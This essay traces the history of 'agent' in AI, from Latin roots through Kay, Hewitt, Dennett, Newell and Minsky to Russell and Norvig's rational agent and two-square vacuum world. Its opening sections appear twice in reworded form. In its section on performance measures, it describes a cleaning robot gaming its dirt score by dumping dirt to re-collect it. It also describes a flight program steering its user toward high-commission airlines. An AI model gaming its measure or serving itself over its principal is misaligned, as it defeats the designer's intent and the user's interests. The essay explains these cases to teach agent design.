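# What "agent" has meant in AI, from rational-agent textbooks to agentic products

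## Where did AI get the word "agent"?

In artificial intelligence (AI), an *agent* is a system that acts, as opposed to one that only stores, sorts or calculates. AI researchers have never agreed on a much narrower definition. Over the decades they have applied the word to programs that run errands for a person, idealised decision-makers, programs built around beliefs and intentions, learners that collect reward and, since about 2023, large language models that call software tools in a loop. Companies sell products called agents, and safety researchers, lawyers and economists argue about what such products may do. The word had two meanings long before anybody built a computer.

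"Agent" comes from the Latin *agens*, "one who is doing something", the present participle of *agere*, "to drive" or "to do". English writers used the word for whoever or whatever produces an effect, and chemists still speak of a bleaching agent. By the end of the sixteenth century it also meant someone who acts for another person with that person's authority. Travel agents and literary agents are agents in this *representative* sense, and the party they act for is the *principal*.

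A program that books flights can fit one meaning of "agent" well and the other poorly. It is an agent in the sense of one who acts on its own account if it brings the booking about itself, by watching fares, choosing one, paying, and trying another airline if the seat goes. Nobody else has to want the ticket, so a program that bought cheap seats and resold them for its own profit would qualify. To be an agent in the representative sense, the program must serve the wishes of a traveller who has allowed it to spend her money up to some limit. Cleverness matters much less in this sense, and a simple script that buys the 9.40 to Lisbon every Monday because she told it to is a fair representative, as a messenger is, though it decides nothing. A brilliant program that steers her towards whichever airline pays the highest commission is a poor representative, however effectively it acts.

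In economics, an agent is any decision-maker, such as a household, a firm or a central bank. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) describes agents in this sense as "decision-making entities in economic systems". Such an agent needs preferences and a set of options, but it need not act for anyone else. Economists also study the principal-agent problem, in which an agent acts for a principal whose interests differ from its own.

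Philosophers of action require intention for agency. Donald Davidson argued in *Agency* (1971) that a person is the agent of an event if what she did was intentional under some description. Someone who pours away a cup of coffee, believing it to be tea, is the agent of the coffee's loss because she meant to empty the cup. She would not be the agent if a passer-by had knocked her elbow and made her spill it. By that standard, the flight program is an agent only if it can intend something, which is a demanding requirement for software.

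### The errand-runner

The best-known story of how the word "agent" entered computing comes from Alan Kay, who led the design of the programming language Smalltalk. In *Computer Software*, a September 1984 article for *Scientific American*, Kay wrote that the idea of an agent came from John McCarthy, the computer scientist who named artificial intelligence, in the mid-1950s. According to Kay, Oliver Selfridge, a pioneer of pattern recognition, coined the term a few years later, when both men were at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They imagined a system that could take a goal from a person and work out the necessary computer operations by itself. When it got stuck, it would ask for advice and accept the answer in human terms. Kay described it as a soft robot that lived inside the computer's world.

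That sketch already has both everyday meanings of "agent". The soft robot acts on its own, and it does so because a person gave it the goal.

Other documents from the period are consistent with the story, though the evidence is stronger for Selfridge's part than for McCarthy's. In 1958 McCarthy proposed an "advice taker", a program that people would improve by telling it things, and his worked example was getting from a desk at home to the airport. In April 1968 J. C. R. Licklider and Robert Taylor, who each ran the computing office of the US Defense Department's research agency, published *The Computer as a Communication Device*. They predicted that every user of a computer network would have an OLIVER, an "on-line interactive vicarious expediter and responder". They chose the acronym to honour Oliver Selfridge, whom they credited with originating the concept.

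Licklider and Taylor's OLIVER would be a complex of programs and data that "acts on behalf of its principal" and takes care of minor matters. It would keep notes on what its owner read and bought, and from whom. It would know whom she would do favours for and with what priority, who had permission to open which of her files, and what her employer's rules were on proprietary information. A human deputy also has to learn the principal's wishes and the limits of the deputy's own authority. Although the passage describes this relationship and uses the word "principal", it doesn't use the word "agent".

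People who designed computers for the public kept using "agent" to mean something that runs errands for its user. In a 1984 interview, which the programmer Simon Willison has republished, Steve Jobs called the computers of the day tools that respond when asked. He predicted that the next stage would be computers as "agents", "as if there's a little person inside that box" who anticipates what the owner wants. Three years later Apple made a film about such a machine for a conference speech by its chief executive, John Sculley. Willison (2024) recounts in *Apple's Knowledge Navigator concept video (1987)* that the film had input from Kay and featured an agent called Phil, who could talk to his user, do research and look after the calendar.

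### Actors

Bent gives a different origin for the term, identifying the first indexed publication to contain it as *A Universal Modular ACTOR Formalism for Artificial Intelligence* (Hewitt, Bishop and Steiger, 1973). Carl Hewitt and his co-authors at MIT wanted to build every AI program from a single kind of object. They named it the actor and explained it as "an active agent which plays a role on cue according to a script".

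An actor can be much simpler than that sentence suggests. It is anything that can receive a message and react to it, and Hewitt and colleagues counted functions, data structures, databases and even numbers as special cases. One of their simplest actors is a memory cell. If a programmer creates a cell that holds 3, a message asking for its contents brings back 3. After another message sets it to 4, the same request brings back 4. That cell is an active agent in the 1973 sense. If somebody wrote the flight program in this style, the traveller's €300 fare limit and the list of flights would both be actors.

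Hewitt and colleagues had engineering reasons for the theatrical vocabulary. Ordinary programs of the time kept instructions in one place and data in another, and control jumped between them. Hewitt and colleagues wanted data and control to travel together in messages, so that many processors could work at once without a central supervisor. Every actor had an "intention", which was not intention in Davidson's sense but a check that the conditions for using the actor held, similar to the terms of a contract. Every actor also had a scheduler and a "banker" to monitor its use of time and space. One design rule was "Every actor should act for himself or delegate the responsibility", and they described the delegation as passing the buck. For teaching, they borrowed Seymour Papert's picture of computation as the work of a "little man" and extended it to a cooperating society of little men who ask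 one another for favours.

*Actor Induction and Meta-evaluation*, by Hewitt, Bishop and colleagues, used the same sentence. In the abstract for a later book on the model, reproduced on Papers We Love's *Actors*, Gul Agha defined an actor as "a computational agent which has a mail address". Agha's agent can send messages, create new actors and determine how it will handle the next message it receives.

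Kay's story and Bent's claim are compatible, because Kay was writing about talk at MIT and Bent about print. Readers have tended to rely too heavily on both. Kay was a schoolboy in the mid-1950s, so he was repeating what others had told him, some twenty-five years after the event, and he cited no document. His article is good evidence of what a well-connected insider understood by "agent" in 1984 and whom he credited with it, but weak evidence of who first said the word. The OLIVER essay does make Selfridge's authorship of the idea more believable.

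The first indexed use of a word shows only that the word was in use by then. It depends on what the index covers, and Bent does not name the index. Even the year is uncertain, because a technical report with the same title dates from December 1972. More importantly, Hewitt and colleagues used "agent" as an ordinary English word to explain their own term, "actor". They thanked Kay for his influence and for long discussions, but the debt they acknowledged was for the idea of passing messages between objects, not for the word "agent". Bent also suggests that AI probably borrowed the word from fields such as physics and biology, but the early descriptions point instead to human deputies and stage players.

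### The intentional stance

A memory cell and a soft robot are both called "agents" because of what they do, but that doesn't settle when something a machine does counts as acting. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a way to avoid this question in *Intentional Systems* (1971), and several later definitions of an AI agent depend on his approach.

Dennett began with a chess-playing computer and asked how an opponent might predict its next move. She could take the *physical stance* and calculate from the state of the circuits, which is hopeless in practice. She could take the *design stance* and reason from its program, assuming it runs as designed. Or she could take the *intentional stance*, as chess players do, and ask what the best move would be for someone who wants to win and knows the rules and the position. A predictor taking this stance treats the system as rational, works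 out which beliefs it ought to have given its situation and which desires it ought to have given its purpose, and expects it to do whatever would serve those desires if the beliefs were true.

The thermostat came into Dennett's argument later, in *True Believers* (1981), as the simplest case. One can say that a thermostat turns on the boiler because it believes the room is too cold and wants it warmer. This predicts its behavior correctly but adds little, because anyone who knows that a metal strip bends as it cools and closes a switch can make the same prediction without mentioning belief. The supposed belief also has little to do with rooms, since the same device, connected to different inputs and outputs, could regulate the water level in a tank or the speed of a train. Dennett thought that as a system gains more senses, more ways to act and richer connections with its surroundings, the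 beliefs and desires we attribute to it become harder to reinterpret and harder to do without, but he saw no point at which real belief suddenly begins.

John Searle objected to this kind of reasoning in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). Answering McCarthy, who had also ascribed beliefs to thermostats, he argued that a theory that cannot distinguish a thermostat from a person is no longer a theory of mind. Dennett had a partial reply. One could describe a lectern as a rational being that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, but nobody learns anything from this, since one could already predict that the lectern would not move. The intentional stance is therefore justified only when it predicts something that would otherwise be impossible or very laborious to predict. This test excludes lecterns and leaves thermostats as a borderline case,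 but it does not settle whether anything is really being believed.

The stance works well for the flight program. A traveller who treats the program as wanting a cheap morning fare, and knows which fares it has found, can predict what it will buy without reading its code. The traveller doesn't have to settle whether the program intends to buy the ticket, which Davidson would require of an agent.

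### The knowledge level

AI acquired its own version of this idea in August 1980, in *The Knowledge Level*, Newell's (1980) address as the first president of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. AI researchers usually cite the 1982 journal printing. Engineers already describe the same computer at several levels, as electronic devices, as circuits, as logic and as a program that manipulates symbols. Each level has its own medium, components and laws of behaviour. Newell proposed another level above these, where the medium is knowledge and the system is called "the agent".

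Newell's agent consists only of a body that can act, a body of knowledge and a set of goals. Under its single law, the *principle of rationality*, the agent selects an action if it knows that the action will lead to one of its goals. Newell left out the agent's internal workings so that a person could predict its behaviour without knowing them. In his everyday example, a diner complains that his friend knows where the restaurant is and said she would come, and he cannot understand why she has not arrived. The diner is reasoning at the knowledge level, and his puzzlement shows how strongly he expects her knowledge and goals to predict what she does.

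Newell's law does not always determine a single action, because "selecting" an action only puts it in a set of candidates. Suppose the flight program can choose among a 6.15 departure at €140, an 8.30 at €210 and a 14.00 at €95. The goal of arriving before noon selects {6.15, 8.30}, and the law gives no reason to prefer either. A second goal, to spend less than €150, selects {6.15, 14.00}. Newell added a rule that an agent prefers to satisfy its goals jointly, so it takes the intersection of the two sets, which is the 6.15. If the 6.15 sells out, no remaining flight meets both goals, and the law no longer determines a choice. One can add preferences between goals, and expected values for uncertain outcomes, as decision theorists had done. Newell conceded that such additions never produce a principle that determines the action in every situation.

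He also rejected the obvious solution of giving the agent a complete ranking of all possible outcomes. He thought this would defeat the purpose, because the ranking would dictate the choice directly and knowledge would no longer connect actions with goals. His principle includes no concept of a *best* action, which distinguishes it from the economist's account of an agent and from the textbook definition that AI students would learn in the 1990s.

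Newell went further than Dennett by proposing that having a knowledge level is a fact about a system. In 1971 Dennett had held that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to someone who is trying to predict it. Newell insisted that the levels of a computer are "not just a point of view". He argued that not every electronic circuit can be described as a logic circuit, so when the description fits, that is a fact about the circuit. He extended this to the knowledge level as a scientific hypothesis, which he said might turn out to be "dead wrong". Their views were still fairly close, since Newell allowed that the knowledge level is only an approximation, with no guarantee of how much behaviour it covers, and by 1981 Dennett was arguing that the patterns visible from the intentional stance are objectively there. But if two observers disagree about whether a program is an agent, Newell's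 view implies that one of them is mistaken.

### Mindless parts and whole societies

Newell remarked that there is no way to build complex agents out of simpler ones at the knowledge level. Marvin Minsky, a founder of MIT's AI laboratory, used the same word for the simple parts that he thought make up a mind. In the *Prologue* to *The Society of Mind* (1986), he described these agents as small processes, "each mindless by itself", and proposed that intelligence comes from the way they connect. Each agent can do only some simple thing that needs no thought.

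Minsky's running example was a child stacking blocks. An agent named Builder makes towers by switching on other agents, which find a block, grasp it and put it in place. From outside, Builder seems to know how to build towers, but inside there is no such knowledge, only parts that turn one another on and off. Minsky used *agent* for the inside view, in which Builder is a simple switch, and *agency* for the outside view, which takes in everything Builder accomplishes with the help of the agents it switches on. In his vocabulary, the routine that compares two departure times is an agent, and the whole flight program, which Newell would have called the agent, is an agency.

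Within six years, two of the most senior people in the field had published opposite usages of "agent". Newell used the word for a whole system, viewed without its parts and rational by definition, while Minsky used it for one of the parts, which has no real goals or knowledge. I have found no sign that either usage replaced the other, and in a sense both fit Hewitt's actors, which could be as small as a number and could also make up a society.

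## Where did AI get the word "agent"?

In artificial intelligence (AI), an *agent* is a system that acts, as opposed to one that only stores, sorts or calculates. AI researchers have never agreed on a much more precise definition. They have applied the word to programs that run errands for a person, idealised decision-makers, programs built around beliefs and intentions, learners that collect reward and, since about 2023, large language models that call software tools in a loop. Companies sell products called agents, and safety researchers, lawyers and economists argue about what these products may do. The word already had two meanings long before computers existed.

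"Agent" comes from *agens*, the present participle of the Latin *agere*, to drive or to do. An *agens* is one who is doing something. English writers used the word for whoever or whatever produces an effect, and chemists still speak of a bleaching agent. By the end of the sixteenth century, the word also meant a deputy, someone who acts for another person with that person's authority. Travel agents and literary agents are agents in this *representative* sense. The party they act for is the *principal*.

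A program that books flights can be an agent in one sense without being an agent in the other. It is an agent in the sense of one who acts on its own account if it brings the booking about itself, by watching fares, choosing one, paying, and trying another airline if the seat goes. It doesn't have to do this for anyone else, so a program that bought cheap seats and resold them for its own profit would count. To be an agent in the representative sense, it must serve the wishes of a traveller who has allowed it to spend her money up to some limit. This sense depends much less on how clever the program is. A simple script that buys the 9.40 to Lisbon every Monday because she told it to is a fair representative, as a messenger is, even though it decides nothing. If a brilliant program steers her towards whichever airline pays the highest commission, it represents her poorly, even though it acts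 very effectively.

To an economist, an agent is any decision-maker. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) describes agents in this sense as "decision-making entities in economic systems". That includes households, firms and central banks. Such an agent needs preferences and a set of options, but it doesn't have to act for anyone else. Economists also study agents who do act for someone else, a principal, and whose interests differ from the principal's. They call this the principal-agent problem.

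Philosophers of action require an agent to act with intention. Donald Davidson argued in *Agency* (1971) that a person is the agent of an event if what she did was intentional under some description. Someone who pours away a cup of coffee, believing it to be tea, is the agent of the spill because she meant to empty the cup. She would not be the agent if a passer-by had knocked her elbow and made her spill it. By that standard, the flight program is an agent only if it can intend something, which is a demanding requirement for software.

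### The errand-runner

The best-known story of how the word entered computing comes from Alan Kay, who led the design of the programming language Smalltalk. In *Computer Software*, a September 1984 article in *Scientific American*, Kay wrote that John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, had the idea of an agent in the mid-1950s, and that Oliver Selfridge, a pioneer of pattern recognition, coined the term a few years later, when both men were at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). According to Kay, they envisioned a system that could take a goal from a person and work out the necessary computer operations. When it got stuck, it would ask for advice and accept the answer in human terms. Kay described it as a soft robot inside the computer's world.

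The soft robot in that sketch already fits both everyday meanings of "agent", since it acts on its own and does so because a person gave it a goal.

Other documents from the period fit the story. In 1958 McCarthy proposed an "advice taker", a program that people would improve by telling it things, and his worked example was getting from a desk at home to the airport. The evidence for Selfridge's part is stronger. In April 1968 J. C. R. Licklider and Robert Taylor, who at different times ran the computing office of the US Defense Department's research agency, published an essay called *The Computer as a Communication Device*, later reprinted in Digital Equipment Corporation's *In Memoriam* (1990), a tribute to Licklider. They predicted that every user of a computer network would have an OLIVER, an "on-line interactive vicarious expediter and responder", named in honour of Oliver Selfridge,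 whom they credited with originating the concept.

Licklider and Taylor's OLIVER would be a complex of programs and data that "acts on behalf of its principal" and takes care of minor matters. It would keep notes on what its owner read and bought, and store information about whom she would do favours for and with what priority, who had permission to open which of her files, and her organisation's rules on proprietary information. A human deputy has to learn much the same things about a principal's wishes and the limits of the deputy's authority. The passage does not use the word "agent", although it does use "principal".

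People who designed computers for the public kept using "agent" to mean something that runs errands for its user. In a 1984 interview, part of which the programmer Simon Willison has republished, Steve Jobs described the computers of the day as tools that merely respond. He predicted that computers would next become "agents", "as if there's a little person inside that box" who anticipates what the owner wants. Three years later, Apple made a film about such a machine for a conference speech by its chief executive, John Sculley. Willison (2024) recounts in *Apple's Knowledge Navigator concept video (1987)* that the project had input from Kay and that the film featured an agent called Phil. Agents like Phil would talk to their users, do research and manage their calendars.

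### Actors

According to Bent, however, the first indexed publication to contain the term is *A Universal Modular ACTOR Formalism for Artificial Intelligence* (Hewitt, Bishop and Steiger, 1973). Carl Hewitt and his co-authors at MIT wanted a single kind of object from which every AI program could be built. They called it the actor and described it as "an active agent which plays a role on cue according to a script".

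The formalism requires much less of an actor than the sentence suggests. An actor is anything that can receive a message and react to it, and Hewitt and colleagues counted functions, data structures, databases and even numbers as special cases. One of their simplest actors, and so an active agent in the 1973 sense, is a memory cell. If a programmer creates a cell that holds 3, a message asking for its contents returns 3. After another message sets the cell to 4, the same request returns 4. If the flight program were written in this style, the traveller's €300 fare limit and the list of flights would both be actors.

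Hewitt and colleagues had engineering reasons for the theatrical vocabulary. They wanted data and control to travel together in messages, so that many processors could work at once without consulting a shared global state. Every actor had an "intention", which was a check that the conditions for using it held, something like the terms of a contract. This is a different sense of the word from Davidson's. Every actor also had a scheduler, which determined when it ran, and a "banker", which tracked the time and space it used. One design rule was: "Every actor should act for himself or delegate the responsibility". They described this delegation as passing the buck. For teaching, they borrowed Seymour Papert's picture of computation as the work of a "little man" and extended it to a cooperating society of little men who ask one another to perform tasks.

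*Actor Induction and Meta-evaluation*, by Hewitt, Bishop and colleagues, used the same sentence again. In the abstract for a later work on the model, available on Papers We Love's *Actors*, Gul Agha defined an actor as "a computational agent which has a mail address". This agent can send messages, create new actors and determine how it will handle the next message it receives.

Kay's story and Bent's claim do not contradict each other, because Kay was writing about talk at MIT and Bent about print, but neither establishes much. Kay was a schoolboy in the mid-1950s, so he was repeating what others had told him, some twenty-five years after the event, and he cited no document. His article is good evidence of what a well-connected insider understood by "agent" in 1984 and whom he credited with it, but weak evidence of who first said the word. The OLIVER essay does make it more believable that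 Selfridge came up with the idea.

The first indexed use of "agent" shows only that the word was in use by then. It depends on what the index covers, and Bent does not name the index when making the claim. Even the year is uncertain, since a technical report with the same title dates from December 1972. The larger problem is that Hewitt and colleagues were not introducing "agent" as a term. They used the ordinary English word to explain their own term, "actor". They thanked Kay for his influence and for helpful discussions, but the debt they recorded was for the idea of passing messages between objects, not for the word "agent". Bent also suggests that AI probably borrowed the word from fields such as physics and biology, but the early descriptions refer to human deputies and stage players.

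### The intentional stance

A memory cell and a soft robot are both "agents" because of what they do, which raises the question of when a machine's behavior counts as action. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett offered a way to avoid this question in *Intentional Systems* (1971), and several later definitions of an AI agent depend on his approach.

Dennett began by asking how an opponent might predict a chess computer's next move. She could take the *physical stance* and calculate from the state of the circuits, which is hopeless in practice. She could take the *design stance* and work from knowledge of the program, assuming it runs as designed. Or she could take the *intentional stance*, as chess players do, and ask what the best move would be for someone who wants to win and knows the rules and the position. A predictor taking this stance treats the system as rational, works out what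 it ought to believe given its situation and want given its purpose, and expects it to do whatever would serve those desires if its beliefs were true.

Dennett added the thermostat to his argument later, in *True Believers* (1981), as the simplest case. We can correctly predict that a thermostat will turn on the boiler by saying that it believes the room is too cold and wants it warmer. But this helps only slightly, because anyone who knows that a strip of metal bends as it cools and closes a switch can make the same prediction without mentioning belief. The supposed belief is also barely about rooms, since the same device connected to different inputs and outputs would regulate the water level in a tank or the speed of a train. Dennett thought that as a system gains more senses, more ways to act and richer connections with its surroundings, the beliefs and desires we attribute to it become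 harder to reinterpret as being about something else, and harder to do without. He saw no point along the way at which real belief suddenly begins.

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), John Searle responded to McCarthy, who had also ascribed beliefs to thermostats. Searle objected that a theory that does not distinguish a thermostat from a person is not a theory of mind. Dennett's *True Believers* contains a partial reply. He observed that a lectern could be treated as a rational being that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. Treating it this way teaches us nothing, since anyone could already predict that the lectern would not move. The intentional stance is therefore justified only when it lets us predict something that would otherwise be impossible or very laborious to predict. This test excludes lecterns but leaves thermostats as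 a borderline case, and it will not satisfy a critic who wants to know whether the system really believes anything.

The stance works well for the flight program. A traveller who treats the program as wanting a cheap morning fare, and knows which fares it has found, can predict what it will buy without reading its code. The prediction doesn't require the program to *intend* the purchase, as Davidson's agent would have to.

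### The knowledge level

AI acquired its own version of this idea in August 1980, when Newell (1980) gave *The Knowledge Level* as his address as the first president of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. (AI researchers usually cite the 1982 journal printing.) Engineers already described a computer at several levels, as electronic devices, as circuits, as logic and as a program that manipulates symbols. Each level has its own medium, components and laws of behaviour. Newell proposed another level above these, where the medium is knowledge and the system is called "the agent".

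Newell's agent consists only of a physical body with which it can act, knowledge and a set of goals. It follows a single law, the *principle of rationality*: if the agent knows that one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it selects that action. Newell deliberately left out the internal machinery so that a person could predict the agent's behaviour without knowing how it works. One of his everyday examples was a diner who complains that his friend knows where the restaurant is and said she would come, and cannot understand why she has not arrived. The diner is reasoning at the knowledge level. He predicted that his friend would come from what she knew and intended, and he trusted that prediction enough to be puzzled when it failed.

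Newell then worked out how far the law determines what an agent does. "Selecting" an action only puts it in a set of candidates. Suppose the flight program can choose among a 6.15 departure at €140, an 8.30 at €210 and a 14.00 at €95. The goal of arriving before noon selects {6.15, 8.30}, and the law gives no reason to prefer either. A second goal, to spend less than €150, selects {6.15, 14.00}. Newell added a rule that an agent prefers to satisfy goals jointly, so it takes the intersection of the two sets, which is the 6.15. If the 6.15 sells out, the sets shrink to {8.30} and {14.00}, which have no flight in common, and the law no longer determines a choice. One can add preferences between goals, and expected values for uncertain outcomes, as decision theorists had done, but Newell conceded that such additions never produce a principle that determines the action in every situation.

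He also rejected the obvious solution of giving the agent a complete ranking of all possible outcomes. He thought this would abandon the project, because the ranking would determine the choice directly and knowledge would no longer connect actions with goals. His principle contains no idea of a *best* action, unlike the economist's view of an agent and the textbook definition that AI students would learn in the 1990s.

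In 1971 Dennett held that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to someone who is trying to predict it. Newell made a stronger claim, insisting that the levels of a computer are "not just a point of view". He argued that not every electronic circuit can be described as a logic circuit, so whether the description fits is a fact about the circuit. He proposed that having a knowledge level is likewise a fact about some systems, and he presented this as a scientific hypothesis that might turn out to be "dead wrong". Their views were closer in other respects. Newell allowed that the knowledge level is only an approximation, with no guarantee of how much behaviour it covers, and by 1981 Dennett was arguing that the patterns visible from the intentional stance are objectively there. But if two observers disagree about whether a program is an agent, Newell's view implies that one of them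 is mistaken.

### Mindless parts and whole societies

Newell remarked that at the knowledge level there is no way to build complex agents from components. Marvin Minsky, a founder of MIT's AI laboratory, used "agent" for the components themselves. In the *Prologue* to *The Society of Mind* (1986), he proposed that a mind consists of many small processes, "each mindless by itself", which he called agents. In his account, each agent can do only some simple thing that needs no thought, and intelligence comes from the way the agents connect.

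Minsky's running example was a child stacking blocks. An agent named Builder makes towers by switching on other agents, which find a block, grasp it and put it in place. From outside, Builder seems to know how to build towers, but inside it has no such knowledge, only parts that turn one another on and off. Minsky used *agent* for the simple switch seen from inside and *agency* for everything the switch accomplishes with the help of its subordinates. In his vocabulary, the routine that compares two departure times is an agent, and the whole flight program, which Newell would have called the agent, is an agency.

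Researchers in distributed AI, the study of how several problem-solving programs can share a job, mostly wanted something in between, a group of programs that were each a whole problem-solver. Hewitt (1976), in *Viewing Control Structures as Patterns of Passing Messages*, had already moved on from little men to a "society of experts". He asked what conventions of discourse would let the experts solve problems together, and whether control and information should be centralized or distributed. The field held its first workshop at MIT in 1980. In one well-known project, Victor Lesser and Daniel Corkill simulated a network of listening stations that each covered only part of a region and had to exchange partial guesses with their neighbours to track vehicles. In Reid Smith's contract net, also from 1980, a program with a task to hand out announced it, other programs bid, and the first program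 awarded the contract. The contractor worked for the program that hired it, which brought back the sense of "agent" as a representative, though the principal was now also a program.

The word "agent" spread through this work gradually. Bent cites Chytil (1980) for AI systems that work in symbiosis with people, and McDaniel (1984) for several agents with goals and plans in a single environment. At first, designers could assume that all the programs had compatible goals, since one team had usually written them all. Jeffrey Rosenschein and Michael Genesereth named this the benevolent agent assumption in *Deals Among Rational Agents* (1985) and dropped it. Their agents could have conflicting goals and reached deals by exchanging promises. Bent cites this paper for benevolence, one of the properties that some definitions of an agent included, although the paper's purpose was to do without that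 assumption. Bent also cites Galliers (1988) for veracity, the condition that an agent will not knowingly communicate false information. This becomes a sensible requirement once a program has to deal with others whose goals may differ from its own.

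## What did Russell and Norvig mean by a rational agent?

Newell used "agent" to mean a whole system, and Minsky used it to mean a mindless part of one. Most later students learned a definition broad enough to cover both, from *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a textbook that Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig first published in 1995. Russell and Norvig noted in the second edition, published in 2003, that more than 600 universities and colleges had adopted the first.

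In "Intelligent Agents", the second chapter of their textbook, Russell and Norvig (1995) defined an agent as "anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors" and acting on that environment through effectors. A person perceives with eyes and acts with hands, a robot uses cameras and motors, and software receives and outputs strings of bits. A program that books flights perceives a list of fares and acts by paying for one.

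This definition includes agents that perform badly, such as a chess program that gives away its queen in every game. Russell and Norvig separately defined an ideal *rational* agent as one that always takes the action with the highest expected score on a performance measure, given everything it has perceived so far and the knowledge its designers built in. What is rational therefore depends on the measure, the percepts, the built-in knowledge and the available actions. A change in any of them can make a rational program irrational even if its code stays the same.

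Slides for a University of Maryland course on the book, *Intelligent Agents* (2010), give the notation for an agent's behaviour, which the book describes with an *agent function*:

f : P* → A

Here P is the set of possible percepts, P* is the set of all finite sequences of them, and A is the set of actions. Let M be the score and K the built-in knowledge. After percepts p₁ to pₜ, a rational agent chooses

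f(p₁, …, pₜ) = argmax over a in A of E[M | p₁, …, pₜ, K, a]

This is the action a with the highest probability-weighted average score, assuming that the agent keeps choosing well afterwards. The function only pairs histories with actions. The *agent program* is the code that produces those actions, and two very different programs can implement the same function. For example, one calculator might look up square roots in a stored table and another might compute them by Newton's method, but both would give the same answers.

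Whether an agent is rational depends on the score it could expect from its actions, not the score it actually gets. Russell and Norvig imagined a man who sees an old friend across the Champs-Élysées, checks that there is no traffic, starts to cross and is killed by a cargo door that has fallen off an airliner. He acted rationally, since he had no way of foreseeing the door. If he had crossed without looking and been hit by a lorry, he would have acted irrationally, because he could have looked first and doing so would have raised his expected score. Similarly, it is rational for the flight program to pay €140 the day before an unannounced sale, unless it could have checked for sales at no cost and didn't.

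### Who sets the performance measure?

In the 1995 account, outside observers decide what counts as success. Russell and Norvig considered asking the agent how satisfied it was but rejected the idea, because some agents could not answer and others would delude themselves. They observed that people often decide they never wanted what they failed to get.

The measure also need not appear inside the machine. According to a footnote in the 1995 chapter, an agent's goals "do not necessarily have to be represented within the agent" and may simply describe how somebody will judge the design. The designer of the square-root routine had a standard of fifteen correct decimal places in mind and wrote code that meets it, but the code contains no statement that accuracy is good.

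This arrangement makes the designer responsible for choosing the right measure, which is harder than it looks. A designer might score a cleaning robot by the amount of dirt it collects in a shift. In another footnote from 1995, Russell and Norvig warned that a clever agent would then bring in a load of dirt each morning and quickly clean it up. In the third edition's chapter, also called *Intelligent Agents*, they moved the warning into the main text, with a robot that dumps its dirt back on the floor and collects it again. They advised designers to score the state they want, a clean floor, rather than the behaviour they imagine will produce it.

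### The two-square vacuum world

The third edition applies the definition to a world small enough to work out by hand. It has two squares, A and B, and either may be dirty at the start. A vacuum cleaner perceives which square it is in and whether that square is dirty. It can move left, move right or suck up dirt. Clean squares stay clean. The measure awards one point for each clean square at each of 1,000 time steps, so the highest possible score is 2,000.

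The program sucks if its square is dirty and otherwise moves to the other square. Suppose both squares start dirty and the score is counted after each action. The first suck leaves one square clean, for 1 point. Moving across earns another 1, because the second square is still dirty. The third action cleans that square, so it and the remaining 997 actions earn 2 points each. The total over 1,000 steps is 1 + 1 + 1,996 = 1,998. No program could do better, since cleaning both squares takes at least two sucks and a move. The program also gets the best possible score from every other starting position, so it is rational no matter how likely the squares are to start dirty.

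The program has no memory, no plan and no representation of a clean floor, so it can't detect that the job is finished and moves back and forth between two clean squares until time runs out. The original measure has no penalty for moving. If the designer subtracts one point per move, as Russell and Norvig suggested, the same program loses about half its score. A better program remembers whether it has seen both squares clean and, once it has, does nothing. The scores are as follows.

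| Dirt at the start | Simple rule, free moves | Simple rule, 1 point per move | Rule with memory, 1 point per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither square | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,999 |
| Starting square only | 2,000 | 1,001 | 1,999 |
| Other square only | 1,999 | 1,000 | 1,998 |
| Both squares | 1,998 | 1,000 | 1,997 |

A program without memory could avoid the shuttling by always stopping in B, but if it started there it would never clean A.

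If the cleaner loses a point for each move, the rational choice also depends on its prior knowledge. A cleaner that starts in a clean square has to decide whether to give up a point to check the other one. If the other square is dirty, checking gains 999 points, so the trip is worthwhile whenever the probability of dirt there is above 1 in 999. A cleaner with good reason to think the probability is lower should stay where it is. If clean squares could become dirty again, it would have to go back and check from time to time.

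### Which agents contain a goal?

Russell and Norvig sorted agent programs by what they contain. The vacuum cleaner's rule makes it a *simple reflex agent*, which responds only to its current percept. A flight program of this kind might buy any ticket to Lisbon under €100. A *model-based reflex agent* also keeps track of things it can't currently perceive. It might store yesterday's fares and buy when prices start to rise. Neither program needs an explicit goal, because the designer has already written a rule for what to do in each case.

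A *goal-based agent* stores a description of the situation it is meant to bring about, such as being in Lisbon before noon, and uses its model of the world to search for actions that lead there. If the airline cancels the morning flight, it can look for a connection through Madrid. If the traveller changes her destination, she only has to change the goal. The designer of a reflex program would have to rewrite its rules.

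A goal only divides outcomes into those that satisfy it and those that don't. A *utility-based agent* gives every outcome a number, its utility, so it can weigh one advantage against another. Newell's agent could not choose between the 8.30 at €210 and the 14.00 at €95. Suppose arriving before noon is worth €150 to the traveller. The 8.30 has a utility of 150 − 210 = −60 and the 14.00 has a utility of −95, so the program buys the 8.30. If the 8.30 has a 30% chance of arriving after noon, its expected utility falls to 0.7 × 150 − 210 = −105, and the program should buy the 14.00.

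The 1995 chapter stops at these four types, and the second edition added a section on *learning agents*. In a learning agent, any of the earlier programs can serve as the part that chooses actions. Another part modifies that program, using feedback from a "critic" that compares results with a fixed standard, and another suggests experiments. A learning agent may therefore contain an explicit goal or none, depending on the program it starts with. The third edition places the standard conceptually outside the agent, which must not adjust it to suit its own behaviour. An automated taxi whose shaken passengers leave no tip might learn to drive more gently, but only if the standard counts a lost tip as bad. This feedback resembles the reward in reinforcement learning.

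### Where the numbers come from

AI took the idea of maximising expected utility from economics. The second edition traces the mathematics of utility through Léon Walras and Frank Ramsey to *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), by the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell credits von Neumann and Morgenstern with combining earlier ideas about rational choice into an axiomatic framework that underlies much of modern economic theory.

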